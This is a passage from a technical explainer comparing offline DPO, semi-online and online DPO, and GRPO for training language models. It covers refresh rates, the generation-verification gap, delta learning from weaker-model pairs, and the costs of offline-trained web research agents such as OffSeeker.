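| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates was enough for the full benefit, since the differences among the last rows are within the noise. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates came close to online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the 10-update version fell behind on Arena-Hard. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly outdated responses do little harm.

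The results also show that starting with on-policy data is not enough, since offline DPO still finished well behind.

### Why new responses help at all

The advantage of online training is puzzling because new responses add no human judgments. The policy writes them, and a reward model scores them using preferences learned only from the same stored pairs. Swamy and colleagues point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information.

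One explanation for offline DPO's disadvantage is the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is often easier than writing one. For example, checking whether a summary leaves out the main point is easier than writing a good summary. A fairly simple reward model can then learn the preferences from limited data, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are best for such simple reward models. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly among a much larger set of policies.

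Swamy and colleagues compared this hypothesis with several others on a summarization task, using Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training to rule out differences between optimizers. They found evidence against attributing the whole advantage to better regularization, easier optimization or a wider range of training data for the reward model. They claim that their own hypothesis faced the least contrary evidence, but not that they have proved it.

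Some of Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their preference models classified 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. It was evidently easier to train a model to judge responses than to build the same judgments into a policy. However, the online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones, even though they classified the stored pairs no better than chance.

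The explanation also suggests that online training should help least on tasks where judging a response is as hard as producing it. The coverage theorem does not contradict Swamy and colleagues' proof that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum, because Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores are bounded, whereas DPO's implicit rewards are not.

### When pairs from weaker models work

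Offline pairs can be useful even if they don't come from the policy. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on responses from two small Qwen 2.5 models. Without using a judge, they always marked the 3-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. DPO raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, gave 63.0.

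The chosen responses were no better than what the policy could already write, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks. Geng and colleagues attribute the gain to delta learning, the idea behind Olmo 3's preference pairs. In a related experiment with weak responses from UltraFeedback, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

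A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how DPO can push a policy far outside the range of its data. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The researchers gave it pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs increased it to 81.1, with almost every word a new heading. The policy had learned to write more headings, and the data set no upper limit because no pair included an answer with too many.

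The size of the quality difference between chosen and rejected responses also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The policy got worse when the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In those datasets, both responses were far better than the policy's own, and DPO made both less likely. Tang and colleagues got similarly disappointing results with pairs from their best online policy.

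These results show that well-chosen fixed pairs can match an expensive offline dataset. The experiments did not include online training, so they do not establish whether offline DPO can match it.

### Research agents trained offline

Online training is especially expensive for agents that search the web, since each attempt involves many searches and page visits. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could perform without it. They first ran SFT on 33,000 successful search sessions from stronger models. This model then attempted each new task several times, a language model scored the attempts, and the two best and two worst formed up to four pairs per task. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

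The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. All six benchmarks consist of difficult questions, and most require extensive web research.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
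| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and each agent led on three benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because the agents also learned from different tasks and search sessions. The benefit of online training can also vary between agents. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, online training raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1, but the score of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive changed little, from 15.7 to 15.1.

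Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, each taking 20 to 30 minutes. Their figure of zero for OffSeeker's search cost leaves out the searches needed to create the data. With at most four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 attempts. At their estimates of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, those attempts would cost at least $315. The saving comes from reusing the stored pairs, since other teams can train on them and a failed training run can be repeated without paying for the searches again.

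### How much of the gap comes from fixed data

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, switching from offline to online DPO, which changed only the data, added 5 points on MATH-500, 30 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Replacing online DPO with GRPO then changed the scores by −1, −8 and +4 points. By this rough division, fixed data account for the whole gap between offline DPO and GRPO on the first two tests and about three-quarters of it on Arena-Hard.

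Xu and colleagues' results are less uniform. New responses closed most of the gap in reward on HH-RLHF. On SafeRLHF, they closed all of the gap in safety but none of the gap in helpfulness. Too few refreshes or poor settings are at least as likely as the DPO loss to explain the failures on code, because online DPO worked well on mathematics, where the labels were also either right or wrong.

Sampling new responses makes DPO much less simple. Lanchantin and colleagues used 8 GPUs to generate responses in addition to 32 for training. Users also have to choose how often to refresh the responses and whether to update the reference model at the same time. Semi-online training makes generation easier to organize, because users can generate all the responses they need until the next refresh in parallel.

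Sampling new responses also brings back some of reinforcement learning's instability. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the sudden divergences in their DPO runs by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits updates when gradients are tiny. On mathematics, responses sometimes became extremely short when the reference model stayed fixed, and the policy's choice of tokens became much less varied. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, but training on both chat and mathematics prompts avoided this loss.

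A team that trains offline can reduce the mismatch by having its own SFT model write the responses, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset first. If the team can label new responses once or twice, it may not need a full online loop. On SafeRLHF, two rounds raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 99.7%.
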